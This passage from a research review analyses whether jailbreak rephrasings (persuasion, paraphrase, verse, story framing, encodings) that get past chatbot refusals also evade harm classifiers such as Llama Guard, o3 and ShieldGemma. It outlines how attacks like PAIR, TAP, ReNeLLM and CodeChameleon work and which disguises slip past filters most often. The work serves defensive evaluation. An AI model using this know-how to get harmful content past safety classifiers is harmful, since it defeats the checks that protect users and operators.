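where $h^l$ is the activity in layer $l$ of the model's $L$ layers, the two $\mu^l$ are averages over known harmful and harmless requests, and the cosine measures how closely two patterns point the same way. A positive score means "harmful".

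Under optimised strings and fixed templates, the refusal signal fell while the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. But persuasive rephrasings in some cases made the harmfulness score negative too, and they are the closest of the three attacks to the rephrasings this report is about. For prompts that the chatbots answered, the table gives the share that each detector flagged, as a range across the three chatbots.

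| Prompts | Llama Guard 3 | Detector of Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised strings | 98–100% | 91–100% |
| Fixed templates | 50–91% | 54–100% |
| Persuasive rephrasings | 0–18% | 42–75% |
| Plain harmful requests | 37–59% | 55–94% |

Llama Guard 3's miss rate was 30 to 46 percentage points higher on the persuasive rephrasings than on the plain requests. Rephrasings that get past refusals therefore seem to get past this classifier too, which counts against the idea that persuasion works only on models that have to be helpful. The rewrites probably also hid or softened the request. But the plain requests came from a different dataset, so they aren't a proper baseline. Zhao and colleagues also counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Some of the persuasive prompts may no longer have been harmful, in which case "safe" was the right label.

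The detector's better results suggest that some of the information Llama Guard 3 missed was available inside the chatbot. This type of detector uses the chatbot's own computation, so it isn't the kind of external filter that Ball and colleagues studied.

These results are more encouraging than those of Wang, Wei and colleagues, who also read internal activity. Both teams drew on the same set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Wang, Wei and colleagues' probes wrongly flagged between 40% and 80% of the questions they tested, while Zhao and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged at most 22% of those that the chatbots had refused. The teams used different subsets and mostly different models, and they read different layers, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap. Zhao and colleagues didn't run the test with harmless content in the grammar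 of a harmful prompt, so their score may also depend partly on phrasing.

### Different attacks, different mechanisms

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes to predict whether an attack would succeed, not whether a prompt was harmful. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, for a reported total of 10,800 attempts, and tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the training data included every attack method, the probes predicted success with over 80% accuracy on three models and at least 70% on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

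They then withheld one method at a time from training. Average accuracy on the withheld method ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe, and was often worse than guessing. The best results came from Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning.

Still, the probes had detected something that affects behaviour. When the team shifted the models' internal activity toward what the best type of probe associated with success, average compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 21% to 41%. Shifting the activity the other way cut compliance to 5%.

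If different attacks succeed for different reasons, there may be no general answer to whether jailbreaks also get past classifiers. A result for persuasion might not hold for verse. But the study doesn't show that harm classifiers fail on new attacks, because its probes predicted whether one particular chatbot would comply. The attacks it tested also include fixed templates and character substitutions, which have little in common with a poem. Kirch and colleagues add that all jailbreaks might share features in a form that their probes couldn't detect.

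### What happens when a model reads a poem

Of these studies, only the one by Sorokoletova and colleagues, on Qwen3-14B, examines a model's internal activity as it processes verse. They recorded attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word when writing the next. They condensed the attention over the first 50 tokens (words or word fragments) of each answer into 72 numbers and trained simple classifiers on them.

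These classifiers distinguished verse prompts from prose with 98.5% accuracy. They predicted whether the answer was harmful with only 66% accuracy for verse and 67% for prose. Always guessing "safe" would have been right for 53% of the verse. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the model's recognition of poetic form is largely separate from its detection of harmful content.

The first result is less surprising given that the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose and had different punctuation, and attention to punctuation was among the strongest cues. The weak second result doesn't show that the model failed to detect the harm, because all the prompts were meant to be harmful and the classifiers were predicting whether the model would refuse. The team also suspects that much of the safety processing happens outside attention. Calculating Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness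 score for the same poems would be more informative. A high score on poems that the model answered would suggest that a classifier could catch them.

One worked example, however, gives a small hint that changes in wording can affect a system that labels text without affecting the chatbot in the same way. When the team removed the technical vocabulary from a poem, it affected how well their annotation system, which used three language models, recognised the harmful part, but the answer's safety label didn't change.

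### Which rephrasings should carry over

Each account predicts something different about an input classifier. Some of these predictions are extrapolations, because most of the papers were written to explain chatbots.

| Account | Rephrasings it should miss | Rephrasings it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Shared gaps in training data | Any style rare in both systems' data, even with the harmful terms left in | Styles that the developer added to the classifier's data |
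| Dependence on familiar words | Rewrites that replace harmful terms with milder ones or metaphors | Verse or archaic prose that keeps the terms |
| Capability gap | Very dense metaphor and obscure jargon | Anything that a small model can follow |
| Competing objectives | Few, mainly those that claim a legitimate purpose | Pressure or flattery around a request that stays in plain view |
| Separate harmfulness and refusal | Rewrites that also lower the internal harmfulness score | Rewrites that only weaken refusal |

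A poem that keeps the harmful terms would distinguish between the first two accounts. A classifier with a gap in its training data should often miss the poem, while one that depends on familiar words should catch it.

The style of the prompt should have little effect on an output classifier as long as the chatbot answers in plain prose. Rephrasings that also disguise the answer, for instance by asking for a story, should be the most likely to get past it.

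## Experiments that run known attacks past classifiers

Xin and colleagues tested ten published attacks on seven chatbots and ran the prompts and answers through six filters. They conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack, so earlier work may have overestimated how often jailbreaks succeed in practice.

Some readable rewrites that work on a chatbot also get past a classifier much more often than plain requests do, but this depends heavily on the classifier. One rewriting attack usually gets past OpenAI's moderation service but has little effect on Llama Guard. In a separate experiment, persuasive rewrites succeeded on 99% of weapons requests without filters and on 0% to 84% with them.

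### The attacks and the filters

The team merged five existing collections of harmful prompts and removed near-duplicates, which left 417 requests. They paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. For example, a request for a bomb-making tutorial was paired with a prompt about how bomb technology has evolved. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10.

None of the ten attacks uses verse or archaic prose, and only some of them are rephrasings in this report's sense:

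- PAIR and TAP come closest. In both, a second language model rewrites the request, often as a task for a journalist or a novelist, reads the chatbot's reply and tries again. TAP explores several rewrites at once and drops the weak ones.
- ReNeLLM paraphrases the request but also misspells words and translates parts of it, then places the result inside an innocuous task such as filling in a table.
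- DeepInception puts the request into a fixed template that sets up a story within a story.
- DrAttack splits the request into fragments and swaps in synonyms.
- CodeChameleon encrypts the request and supplies the code to decrypt it, so it is an encoding attack.

Of the other four attacks, AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to search for readable wording, and AdvPrompter appends a readable phrase to the request. Crescendo works up to the request over several turns, and Adaptive combines a template with a machine-optimised string.

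The six filters differ in what they check for. Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service label harmful content. The team also used o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, for this by asking it whether a text described harmful behaviour. Prompt-Guard and InjecGuard check for signs of an attack, whether or not the text is harmful.

GradSafe pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculates how the safety-related parameters of a Llama 2 chatbot would have to change to make that reply more likely. If the pattern of changes resembles the pattern for known unsafe prompts, it flags the prompt. In their review of guardrails, Wang and colleagues call this type "intra-processing" because it works from a model's internals and needs full access to them.

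The exact model versions are somewhat uncertain because the paper describes the original Llama Guard but links to version 3, and it prints o3's instructions under the heading "O1".

### "At least one filter"

Prompt-Guard flagged nearly all the attack prompts in almost every condition, but it also flagged every harmless prompt, even though the team had set its threshold at 0.99. Its high detection rate is therefore not evidence that it can tell attacks from harmless prompts. If Prompt-Guard is counted, the claim that at least one filter catches nearly every attack is true but uninformative.

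Without Prompt-Guard, the claim rests mostly on o3, which flagged 99% of the direct requests and usually over 90% of the attack prompts. It did worst on prompts aimed at the chatbot Mistral-7B, flagging 73% of PAIR's and only 23% of AutoDAN's. The 23% may be a misprint, since o3 flagged at least 96% of AutoDAN's prompts for other chatbots.

o3 also flagged 14% of the harmless prompts, compared with 6% for Llama Guard and 5% for the OpenAI service. It took about 7 seconds and cost roughly a cent per exchange, while Llama Guard took about 0.03 seconds. o3 would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary users' harmless prompts, because the team chose harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A few of the team's harmless labels are also debatable. For example, many services would want to flag a request for a Twitter thread on common methods of suicide.

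"At least one" is also a generous standard, since an operator doesn't know in advance which filter will catch the next attack. An operator could run all five remaining filters and block whatever any of them flags. Based on their separate false positive rates, this would block between 14% and 43% of the harmless prompts, depending on how much the false positives overlap.

### How much rewriting lowers recall

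The table gives the share of prompts that the three harm filters flagged. The ranges cover five of the chatbots: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Vicuna, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

| Prompts | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 5% | 6% | 14% |
| Direct requests | 77% | 96% | 99% |
| DeepInception (nested story) | 73% | 87–88% | 93–99% |
| TAP (rewrites) | 61–71% | 63–84% | 96–98% |
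| PAIR (rewrites) | 48–61% | 38–82% | 89–98% |
| ReNeLLM (rewrites inside a task) | 29–86% | 86–99% | 91–98% |
| DrAttack (fragments) | 48–61% | 59–66% | 96–98% |
| CodeChameleon (encryption) | 1–10% | 35–56% | 97–99% |

Putting a request in a fictional frame does little by itself to get it past a classifier. DeepInception, which does this, lowered the recall of the OpenAI service by 4 percentage points and that of Llama Guard by 8 or 9. AdvPrompter and Crescendo had even less effect on Llama Guard, which still flagged between 92% and 96% of their prompts. AdvPrompter leaves the original request in the prompt. Crescendo is meant to avoid explicit wording, but all the harm filters flagged its conversations about as often as the direct requests, so the request was probably still fairly explicit in the text they classified.

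Rewriting the request itself has a larger effect. Llama Guard missed 4% of the direct requests, but at least 16% of TAP's prompts and at least 18% of PAIR's. This result fits Sorokoletova and colleagues' finding that harmful terms mattered more than any poetic device.

Classifiers differed widely in how often they flagged ReNeLLM's prompts. On four of the five chatbots, the OpenAI service flagged only 29% to 42% of the prompts, while Llama Guard flagged 86% to 92% of the same prompts. On the fifth, Qwen2.5, the OpenAI service flagged 86%. GradSafe also flagged far more on Qwen2.5, at 98%, than on the other four, where it flagged no more than 3%. The Qwen2.5 prompts may have been less disguised, or the figures reported for that chatbot may contain a mistake.

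GradSafe depends on a chatbot's own reaction to a prompt. It flagged 97% of the direct requests but only 15% of DeepInception's prompts, which barely affected Llama Guard's detection rate. A detector that relies on the same mechanisms as refusal may well fail on the same prompts, though one example isn't enough to establish this.

InjecGuard, a filter that looks for the disguise, flagged 47% of the direct requests. It flagged all the CodeChameleon prompts, which wrap the request in code, but only 22% to 30% of TAP's, which rewrite it in fluent prose. This suggests that some disguises make a request look more like an attack. They can also make it easier for a harm filter to catch, as the OpenAI service's recall rose from 77% to 100% on the Adaptive attack's prompts for four chatbots.

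The published tables contain errors, so patterns that hold across several chatbots are more reliable than any single figure. Llama Guard flagged 92% of the prompts in the ReNeLLM attack on GPT-4 Turbo, so at most 8% could have passed both the input and output checks, but the published figure is 21%. Two GPT-4o rows for different attacks also share eight consecutive figures.

### Harder chatbots, better disguises

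Llama Guard's recall on PAIR's prompts ranged from 87% when the target was Mistral-7B to 38% when it was GPT-4o, even though the filter never interacts with the chatbot. The likely cause is that PAIR stops as soon as a prompt works. Nearly every attack on Mistral-7B succeeded, so many of those prompts were probably early and only lightly disguised. GPT-4o refuses more, so PAIR kept rewriting. Better refusal training could therefore make the successful attacks harder for a classifier to detect, even though there are fewer of them.

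Repeated rewriting may instead have changed the request until there was nothing harmful left to flag. One example in the paper supports this. A PAIR prompt asked GPT-4o for a drink recipe using code names for a banned ingredient and some equipment, and got past the OpenAI service on both input and output. GPT-4o's answer was essentially a recipe for a cocktail with absinthe, lime and basil, so letting it through was at most a minor failure of the filter.

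### Why the pass rate is hard to interpret

Xin and colleagues summarise each combination by its pass rate, the share of attempts in which the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer. They colour the pass rate green where it is lower than the attack success rate without filters and red where it is higher. But if the input filter misses a prompt and the chatbot refuses it, the output filter correctly does not flag the refusal, and the failed attempt counts as a pass.

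In the clearest case, DeepInception on Qwen2.5, 12% of attempts "passed" Llama Guard but none got a harmful answer, so the joint evasion rate was zero. The paper also says that successful attacks on the two Llama chatbots tend to be stealthier because their pass rates are higher, but those chatbots refuse more often, which raises the pass rate by itself.

The published figures do still limit how often the filters missed the successful attacks. Let $s$ be the attack success rate and $m$ the filter's miss rate over all the attack prompts. At most $1-s$ of the attempts were failures, so even if the filter missed every one of those, the remaining misses must have been successes. Therefore

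$$\frac{m-(1-s)}{s} \;\le\; P(M \mid S) \;\le\; \frac{m}{s}$$

where $P(M \mid S)$, as before, is the miss rate on successful attacks (with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1). If nearly every attack succeeds, the two limits almost coincide. The next table applies this to the input filters.

| Attack and chatbot | Attack success rate | OpenAI moderation: misses among successes | Llama Guard: misses among successes |
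|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests, all | (baseline) | 23% | 4% |
| TAP on Mistral-7B | 98% | 28–30% | 11–13% |
| AutoDAN on Mistral-7B | 98% | 50–52% | 32–34% |
| ReNeLLM on Vicuna | 85% | 52–69% | 0–16% |
| ReNeLLM on GPT-4o | 76% | 62–93% | 0–13% |
| PAIR on GPT-4o | 54% | 11–96% | 30–100% |
| CodeChameleon on GPT-4o | 71% | 86–100% | 45–86% |

Transfer occurs, but the amount varies. For TAP on Mistral-7B, it is 7 to 9 percentage points with Llama Guard and 5 to 7 with the OpenAI service. For ReNeLLM on GPT-4o, it is at least 30 points with the OpenAI service, even if the attack worked on every direct request the service missed. With Llama Guard, it could be zero.

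PAIR attacks on GPT-4o produced the most worrying result for Llama Guard. At least 30% of the successful prompts got past it, while at most about 7% of the direct versions of the same requests could have. However, this conclusion depends on one row of a table with known misprints, and that row contains an impossible figure for Prompt-Guard.

The team also plotted detection rates for successful attacks alone, which is the right measure, but only for Mistral-7B. For TAP, AutoDAN and PAIR, this rate can't differ much from the rate over all prompts, because between 94% and 98% of those attacks worked. It is more informative for CodeChameleon, which succeeded 42% of the time. Attacks also needed the least disguise to work on Mistral-7B, so its figures may understate transfer to classifiers for attacks that work on chatbots with better refusal training.

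### Checking the prompt and checking the answer

As expected, the classifiers caught more of the encryption attack, CodeChameleon, when they checked answers instead of prompts. On GPT-4o, the OpenAI service flagged 10% of the prompts and 59% of the answers, and Llama Guard flagged 39% and 85%. Llama Guard flagged more answers than the judge counted as harmful (71%), so their standards evidently differ. The OpenAI service showed a similar gain against ReNeLLM, flagging 29% of the prompts and 57% of the answers.

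The advantage disappears with TAP. On Mistral-7B, where nearly all of TAP's prompts worked, Llama Guard flagged 87% of the prompts and 69% of the answers. The OpenAI service flagged 71% of the prompts and 34% of the answers.

Refusals often explain a low rate of flagged answers, but neither refusals nor the topics of the requests can explain these figures. The Adaptive attack succeeded on 99% of the same requests with the same chatbot, and Llama Guard flagged 99% of the resulting answers, while the OpenAI service flagged 94%. So the answers TAP drew out were much harder to recognise as harmful than the Adaptive attack's answers to the same underlying requests.

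The disguise probably carries over into the answer, since a chatbot told to write a journalist's exposé or a character's monologue will tend to write one. That answer may also be milder or less specific than plain instructions. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Adaptive template might leave traces in the answers that make them easier to flag. But the pattern is the same for Qwen2.5, where Llama Guard flagged 98% of the answers under Adaptive and 80% under TAP.

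Checking both prompts and answers stops fewer attacks than it would if the two checks failed independently. When TAP was used against Mistral-7B, 29% of attempts passed the OpenAI service's prompt check and 28% passed both checks, so checking the answers stopped only another 1% of all attempts. If the checks had failed independently, about 19% would have passed both. With Llama Guard, the prompt check missed 13% and both checks together missed 8%, about twice what independence would give. o3 missed 1%.

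More recent guard models also tend to classify answers less accurately than prompts. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of them unsafe. Four small reasoning models answered the prompts. Two of these had been edited to suppress refusals, which is one way to address the shortage of harmful answers in plain prose. Three larger models labelled all the prompts and answers by majority vote.

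The 18 guard models' average F1 score was 75.8 on prompts, 70.5 on final answers and 66.3 on reasoning traces, the working that a reasoning model writes out before its answer. Fourteen of the models individually scored highest on prompts and lowest on reasoning traces. WildGuard, for example, scored 86 on prompts and 70 on answers. Llama Guard 4 scored 67 on prompts and 63 on answers. The highest scores were 91 on prompts, by PolyGuard-8B, and 86 on answers, by YuFeng-XGuard-8B.

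Reasoning traces create a further problem for output filtering, because a model can set out harmful details in its trace and then refuse in its final answer. An output classifier that checks only the final answer will miss those details, which matters only if the service shows users the trace.

### Persuasion with and without filters

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) measured how often an attack gets a harmful answer through the whole system, which Xin and colleagues' pass rate leaves out. They used Qwen3-14B, the chatbot on which Sorokoletova and colleagues had tested verse, and tried six classifiers in turn, each screening both its input and its output.

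Two design choices make the comparison fairer than most. First, the team set every classifier's thresholds so that each pipeline blocked 15% of a set of harmless queries, so no classifier could look good simply by flagging more. They say 15% is too high for most real services, which favours the defence. Second, an answer counted as harmful only if the judge, GPT-4o, gave it full marks for being both specific and convincing, so vague or off-topic answers didn't count.

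The main outside attack was PAP, short for "persuasive adversarial prompts". GPT-4 rewrote each request using one of five techniques, such as an appeal to logic or to an expert's authority. Each request got 40 attempts, and the attack succeeded if any of them produced a harmful answer. The table gives the share of requests on which it succeeded.

| Classifier on input and output | StrongREJECT (mixed harms) | ClearHarm (weapons) |
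|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 99% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 84% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47% | 77% |
| WildGuard | 41% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B with instructions | 33% | 1% |
| ShieldGemma | 24% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 with instructions | 12% | 0% |

The first row shows that persuasion almost always gets past the chatbot's refusals, and the last row shows that the pair of filters stops every attempt. The paper gives classifier scores for one weapons request that Qwen3-14B answered only after a persuasive rewrite. The Gemma 2 input classifier scored the plain version 1.0000 and the persuasive version 0.9998, both far above the threshold of about 0.05.

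Llama Guard's results are much worse, which matches what Zhao and colleagues found for Llama Guard 3. Allowing 40 attempts exaggerates the weakness somewhat. If each attempt independently succeeded with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success would be $1-(1-p)^{40}$, and a $p$ of under 4% would be enough to produce 77%. But the figure over 40 attempts is the relevant one for someone who can keep trying.

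ShieldGemma, a fine-tuned version of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, let through 13% of the weapons requests, while the unmodified model let through none. A lack of ability therefore doesn't explain the difference between classifiers. The unmodified model had only about a page of instructions and two worked examples, but the instructions told it to treat the user as an insider threat and ignore any stated purpose. The harmful example was a request about toxic substances presented as an academic exercise.

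The best classifier had been set up to detect roughly this disguise. That is a sensible way to build a defence, but it makes the 0% weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a style its instructions didn't cover, such as a poem. The results also don't include how often the classifiers missed the plain requests, so they show joint evasion rates but don't measure transfer.

On StrongREJECT, even the Gemma 2 pipeline let 12% through. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that many StrongREJECT requests have both harmful and innocent uses, so a persuasive version can look legitimate and draw an answer that reads like responsible advice. ClearHarm contains only requests with no innocent use. If their explanation is right, persuasion gets past a good classifier mainly when people might also disagree about whether the request is harmful.

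ReNeLLM gave less consistent results in the same experiment. With up to 200 attempts per request, it succeeded on 76% of the StrongREJECT requests without filters, 1% with Llama Guard 3, and 4% with WildGuard. On the weapons requests, it succeeded on 42% with Llama Guard 3 and 100% with WildGuard. Because results can differ this much by topic, any single figure for a classifier's robustness to a rewriting style needs to specify what the requests were about.

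Some guardrails try to remove the disguise before judging the text. Wang and colleagues describe three of them. SelfDefend first has a language model summarise what the user wants, then decides whether that is an attack. SemanticSmooth and JailGuard paraphrase or translate the prompt and compare the chatbot's responses. In principle, a step like this would turn a ballad about a tiger into a plain question about stealing one. But it adds delay, and it works only if the model doing the summary understands the ballad.

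### Encodings as a contrast

Encodings affect classifiers differently than rephrasings do. CodeChameleon cut Llama Guard's recall to about half its usual level or less, and the OpenAI service detected almost none of the encoded prompts, while o3 still flagged at least 97% of them. The capability gap predicts this pattern. But TAP's prompts are readable and also lowered Llama Guard's recall, so unreadable text isn't the only reason classifiers miss prompts.

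Disguises that garble a request but leave it recognizable are much less effective against classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues also tested Best-of-N, which randomly scrambles letters and changes capitals until a version works, with up to 1,000 attempts per request. It succeeded on 62% of the weapons requests without a classifier and on at most 4% with any of the six classifiers.

In Wu and colleagues' test of ten attack strategies, ciphers and Base64 hurt classifier performance the most on prompts, reasoning traces and answers. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best model on answers overall, scored an F1 of 35 on answers to encoded prompts, and PolyGuard-8B scored 30. On reasoning traces, they scored 39 and 15.

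Those numbers look like a collapse, but F1 depends on how many of the texts are harmful. Small chatbots often can't decode a cipher, so they may have produced few harmful answers to these prompts. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 answers were harmful. At its usual error rates on answers, YuFeng-XGuard-8B would catch about 45 of them, miss 5 and wrongly flag about 140 harmless ones. Its F1 would be

$$\frac{2 \times 45}{2 \times 45 + 5 + 140} \approx 0.38$$

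or 38 on the scale of 0 to 100, close to the 35 that Wu and colleagues report, with no loss of accuracy at all. The real share of harmful answers may have been higher, in which case the encoding did mislead the classifier. Recall and the false positive rate, reported separately for the encoded prompts, would settle it.

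## Tests with reworded text and with unfamiliar prompts

Attacks designed for chatbots often change both the wording of a request and what it asks for, so either change might explain why a classifier misses an attack. Two studies from November 2025 tested classifiers directly, without a chatbot. One reworded texts while keeping their meaning fixed, and the other used new prompts that were unlikely to be in the classifiers' training data.

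In the first study, ordinary paraphrases reversed up to 75% of a guard model's confident "unsafe" labels, though this figure is less alarming than it looks. In the second, the best guard model's accuracy fell from 91% on public prompts to 34% on new ones. That drop is real but has several possible causes. Neither study checked whether its texts get past a chatbot, so neither measures whether rephrasings that do so also get past classifiers.

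### Paraphrases that reverse a label

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six guard models: two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. A small chatbot, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset for detecting subtle hate speech. The same chatbot then paraphrased each answer and discarded any paraphrase it classified as different in meaning. The guard models scored each answer and its remaining paraphrases from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with 0.5 as the threshold.

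The label flip rate is the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase changes the label. Among answers that a guard model first scored as confidently unsafe (0.25 or lower), the rate ranged from 36% for the smaller Granite Guardian to 75% for the smaller Llama Guard. Among answers first scored as confidently safe (0.75 or higher), it was under 1% for all six guard models.

The first group matters more for evasion because a changed label there goes from "unsafe" to "safe". But the study reworded answers rather than prompts, so it is evidence about output classifiers.

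### At least one flip

A label flip rate rises with the number of rewordings researchers try, just as the success rate of persuasion rises with the number of attempts. If each of $n$ rewordings has an independent chance $q$ of changing the label, the rate is $1-(1-q)^n$. If a classifier handles 95% of rewordings correctly, so that $q$ is 5%, its label flip rate is 5% with one rewording, 23% with five, and about 54% with 15.

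Pinneri and Louizos also wrote two sets of 15 to 18 paraphrases by hand. If the machine-made sets were about that size and the flips were independent, rates of 36% to 75% would mean that each paraphrase had only a 3% to 9% chance of changing the label. But flips probably cluster on borderline answers. If half of the answers flipped on every paraphrase and the other half never did, the rate would be 50% for any number of paraphrases.

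To estimate how often the classifier will miss an ordinary user's wording, an operator needs the chance that it misses a single rewording. The label flip rate alone doesn't give that chance. The difference between the two groups still holds, as long as both had similar numbers of paraphrases.

### Small groups without human labels

The confidently unsafe groups were probably small. The paper doesn't give their sizes, but the smaller Granite Guardian's rate of 35.71% matches 5 flips among 14 answers, and the smaller ShieldGemma's 53.12% matches 17 among 32. Larger groups could also give these percentages. If the Granite Guardian group had only 14 answers, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 61%.

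The guard model also assigned the "unsafe" labels itself, and nobody checked them. If it had wrongly flagged a harmless answer, a flip to "safe" would correct the mistake. The label flip rate therefore measures inconsistency, and only some of the flips in the unsafe group are misses.

Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested their filter on a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. At their chosen cut-off, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. The filter probably does better on real paraphrases, because about three quarters of the pairs in that test set were not close in meaning. But one bad paraphrase is enough to count as a flip. In one of their examples, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the larger Llama Guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The second version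 is an ordinary security instruction, so "safe" may well be the right label.

### Training a guard model to agree with itself

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard model to give all the paraphrases of an answer similar scores. Their method needs no human labels:

1. The guard model scores every paraphrase in a set.
2. The training program converts each score $p$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out scores near 0 and 1.
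3. It uses the quartiles $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$ of these values to check whether they lean to one side. The measure is Bowley's skewness, $(Q_1+Q_3-2Q_2)/(Q_3-Q_1)$.
4. It chooses one target score $\hat{p}$ for the whole set. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the target is low, such as the 25th percentile. If a few look much less safe, it is high, such as the 75th. For a balanced set, it is slightly below the middle, at about the 40th.
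5. It adjusts a small set of added parameters to reduce the average distance from the target, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |p_i-\hat{p}|$.

Suppose five paraphrases score 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.70 and 0.90. The last two would get through at a threshold of 0.5. The scores are skewed towards the safe end, so the target is 0.12, and training pulls the two high scores down. If the target were the mean, training would pull the three low scores up to 0.39.

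When Pinneri and Louizos used the mean, flip rates fell further, but so did accuracy. For some models, no answer remained in the confidently unsafe group. A classifier that labels everything safe is perfectly consistent, so a low flip rate means little without a measure of accuracy. If a guard model misclassifies most paraphrases of an answer, consistency training may also teach it to misclassify the rest.

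With the skew-aware target, the flip rate in the confidently unsafe group fell from an average of 52% to 8%. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark of human-labeled answers, rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points.

Part of the fall from 52% to 8% comes from answers moving between groups. The paper also tests temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds value by a constant and so can't change any label at a threshold of 0.5. It still cut the smaller ShieldGemma's flip rate in the confidently unsafe group from 53% to 0%, because it moved answers into the middle group. A fairer comparison divides the answers only at 0.5. By that measure, consistency training lowered the average flip rate among answers labelled unsafe from 68% to 45% and raised it among answers labelled safe from 1.6% to 2.6%.

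The number of answers flagged as unsafe may also have grown. For the smaller Llama Guard, the published rates are consistent with 31 flips among 39 flagged answers before training and 32 among 87 afterwards. If those are the real counts, the model flagged more answers after training, but about as many of them still flipped.

### Shakespeare, legalese and pirates

To test whether the training generalized beyond one model's way of paraphrasing, Pinneri and Louizos had the answers rewritten in four styles that the training hadn't covered: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk. The table gives label flip rates for answers that each guard model first scored as confidently unsafe or confidently safe.

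| Guard model | Unsafe: ordinary paraphrases | Unsafe: unusual styles | Unsafe: unusual styles, after training | Safe: ordinary paraphrases | Safe: unusual styles | Safe: unusual styles, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 58% | 37% | 0.3% | 6% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% | 85% | 27% | 0.8% | 13% | 17% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60% | 20% | 17% | 0.1% | 19% | 27% |
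| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 36% | 27% | 17% | 0.8% | 49% | 30% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 42% | 18% | 0.6% | 10% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 55% | 25% | 0.5% | 12% | 10% |

Training lowered the flip rate among unsafe answers for every model, but these groups were probably small too. The larger Granite Guardian's change from 20% to 17% could reflect one flip in 5 answers before training and one in 6 after. Among safe answers, the rate rose for both Llama Guards and the larger Granite Guardian, making them more likely to flag a harmless answer because of its style, and fell for the other three models.

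The results before training bear more directly on whether style gets past a classifier. Unusual styles reversed an average of 48% of "unsafe" labels, about the same as ordinary paraphrases (52%). But they reversed far more "safe" labels, 18% on average compared with 0.5%. Pirate talk and Shakespearean English therefore seem to have made these guard models more likely to flag answers as unsafe, and there is no sign that they helped unsafe answers get through more than plain rewording did.

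Wang, Wei and colleagues found the opposite with their probes, which mostly labelled unfamiliar harmful prompts harmless. Some of the newly flagged answers may already have been hateful, since a dramatic rewrite can make a veiled insult obvious.

The handwritten refusals are further weak evidence that archaic wording has no special effect. Llama Guard 3 8B gave a mock-archaic refusal beginning "Alas, fair inquirer" an average score of 0.985 and a plain apology 0.981. Each refusal's score fell by more than 0.95 for at least one prompt, so the plain wording was just as prone to occasional large drops.

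### Restyled answers that people relabelled

An earlier study, *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), avoids the two main problems, missing human labels and the "at least one" count. A language model restyled each of 100 chatbot answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, a news report and a story. People then labelled the restyled answers without seeing the original labels, and agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. The table gives each classifier's miss rate.

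| Classifier | Original answers | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

With only 50 harmful answers, one answer changes the miss rate by 2 percentage points, so the small differences aren't meaningful. But storytelling clearly raised the miss rates of the HarmBench classifier and ShieldGemma, and probably WildGuard's. That fits the prediction that a rephrasing is more likely to get past an output classifier if it also disguises the answer. Llama Guard again became stricter. It missed no more of the stories than of the original answers, while its false positive rate rose from 12% to 18%.

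The restyling model could still have blurred some harmful details that people noticed but classifiers missed. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, ruled this out by leaving the answers unchanged and adding fixed text before or after them. They used 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals, and counted a flipped label only if the classifier had labelled the original correctly. For most classifiers, they also scored identical text several times to measure how often the label changes by chance.

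Llama Guard 4 changed 12.3% of its correct "unsafe" labels when the added text claimed a legitimate purpose for the answer. Nearly all of these changes recurred in every repeat of the test. When the additions changed only the tone, it changed 1.7%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard never changed more than 1.2%, which was below its noise level of 1.5%.

A claim about purpose therefore flipped many more verdicts than tone did, as the persuasion results for Llama Guard would suggest. The claim flipped Llama Guard 4's verdicts most often on privacy violations and disinformation, and never on malware. McKenzie and colleagues' distinction between requests with and without innocent uses may explain the difference.

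In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, answers written as acrostics lowered the recall of all seven classifiers tested, including Qwen3Guard. But an acrostic hides part of the message in the layout of the text, so it is closer to an encoding attack than to a change of style.

### Rewording the request

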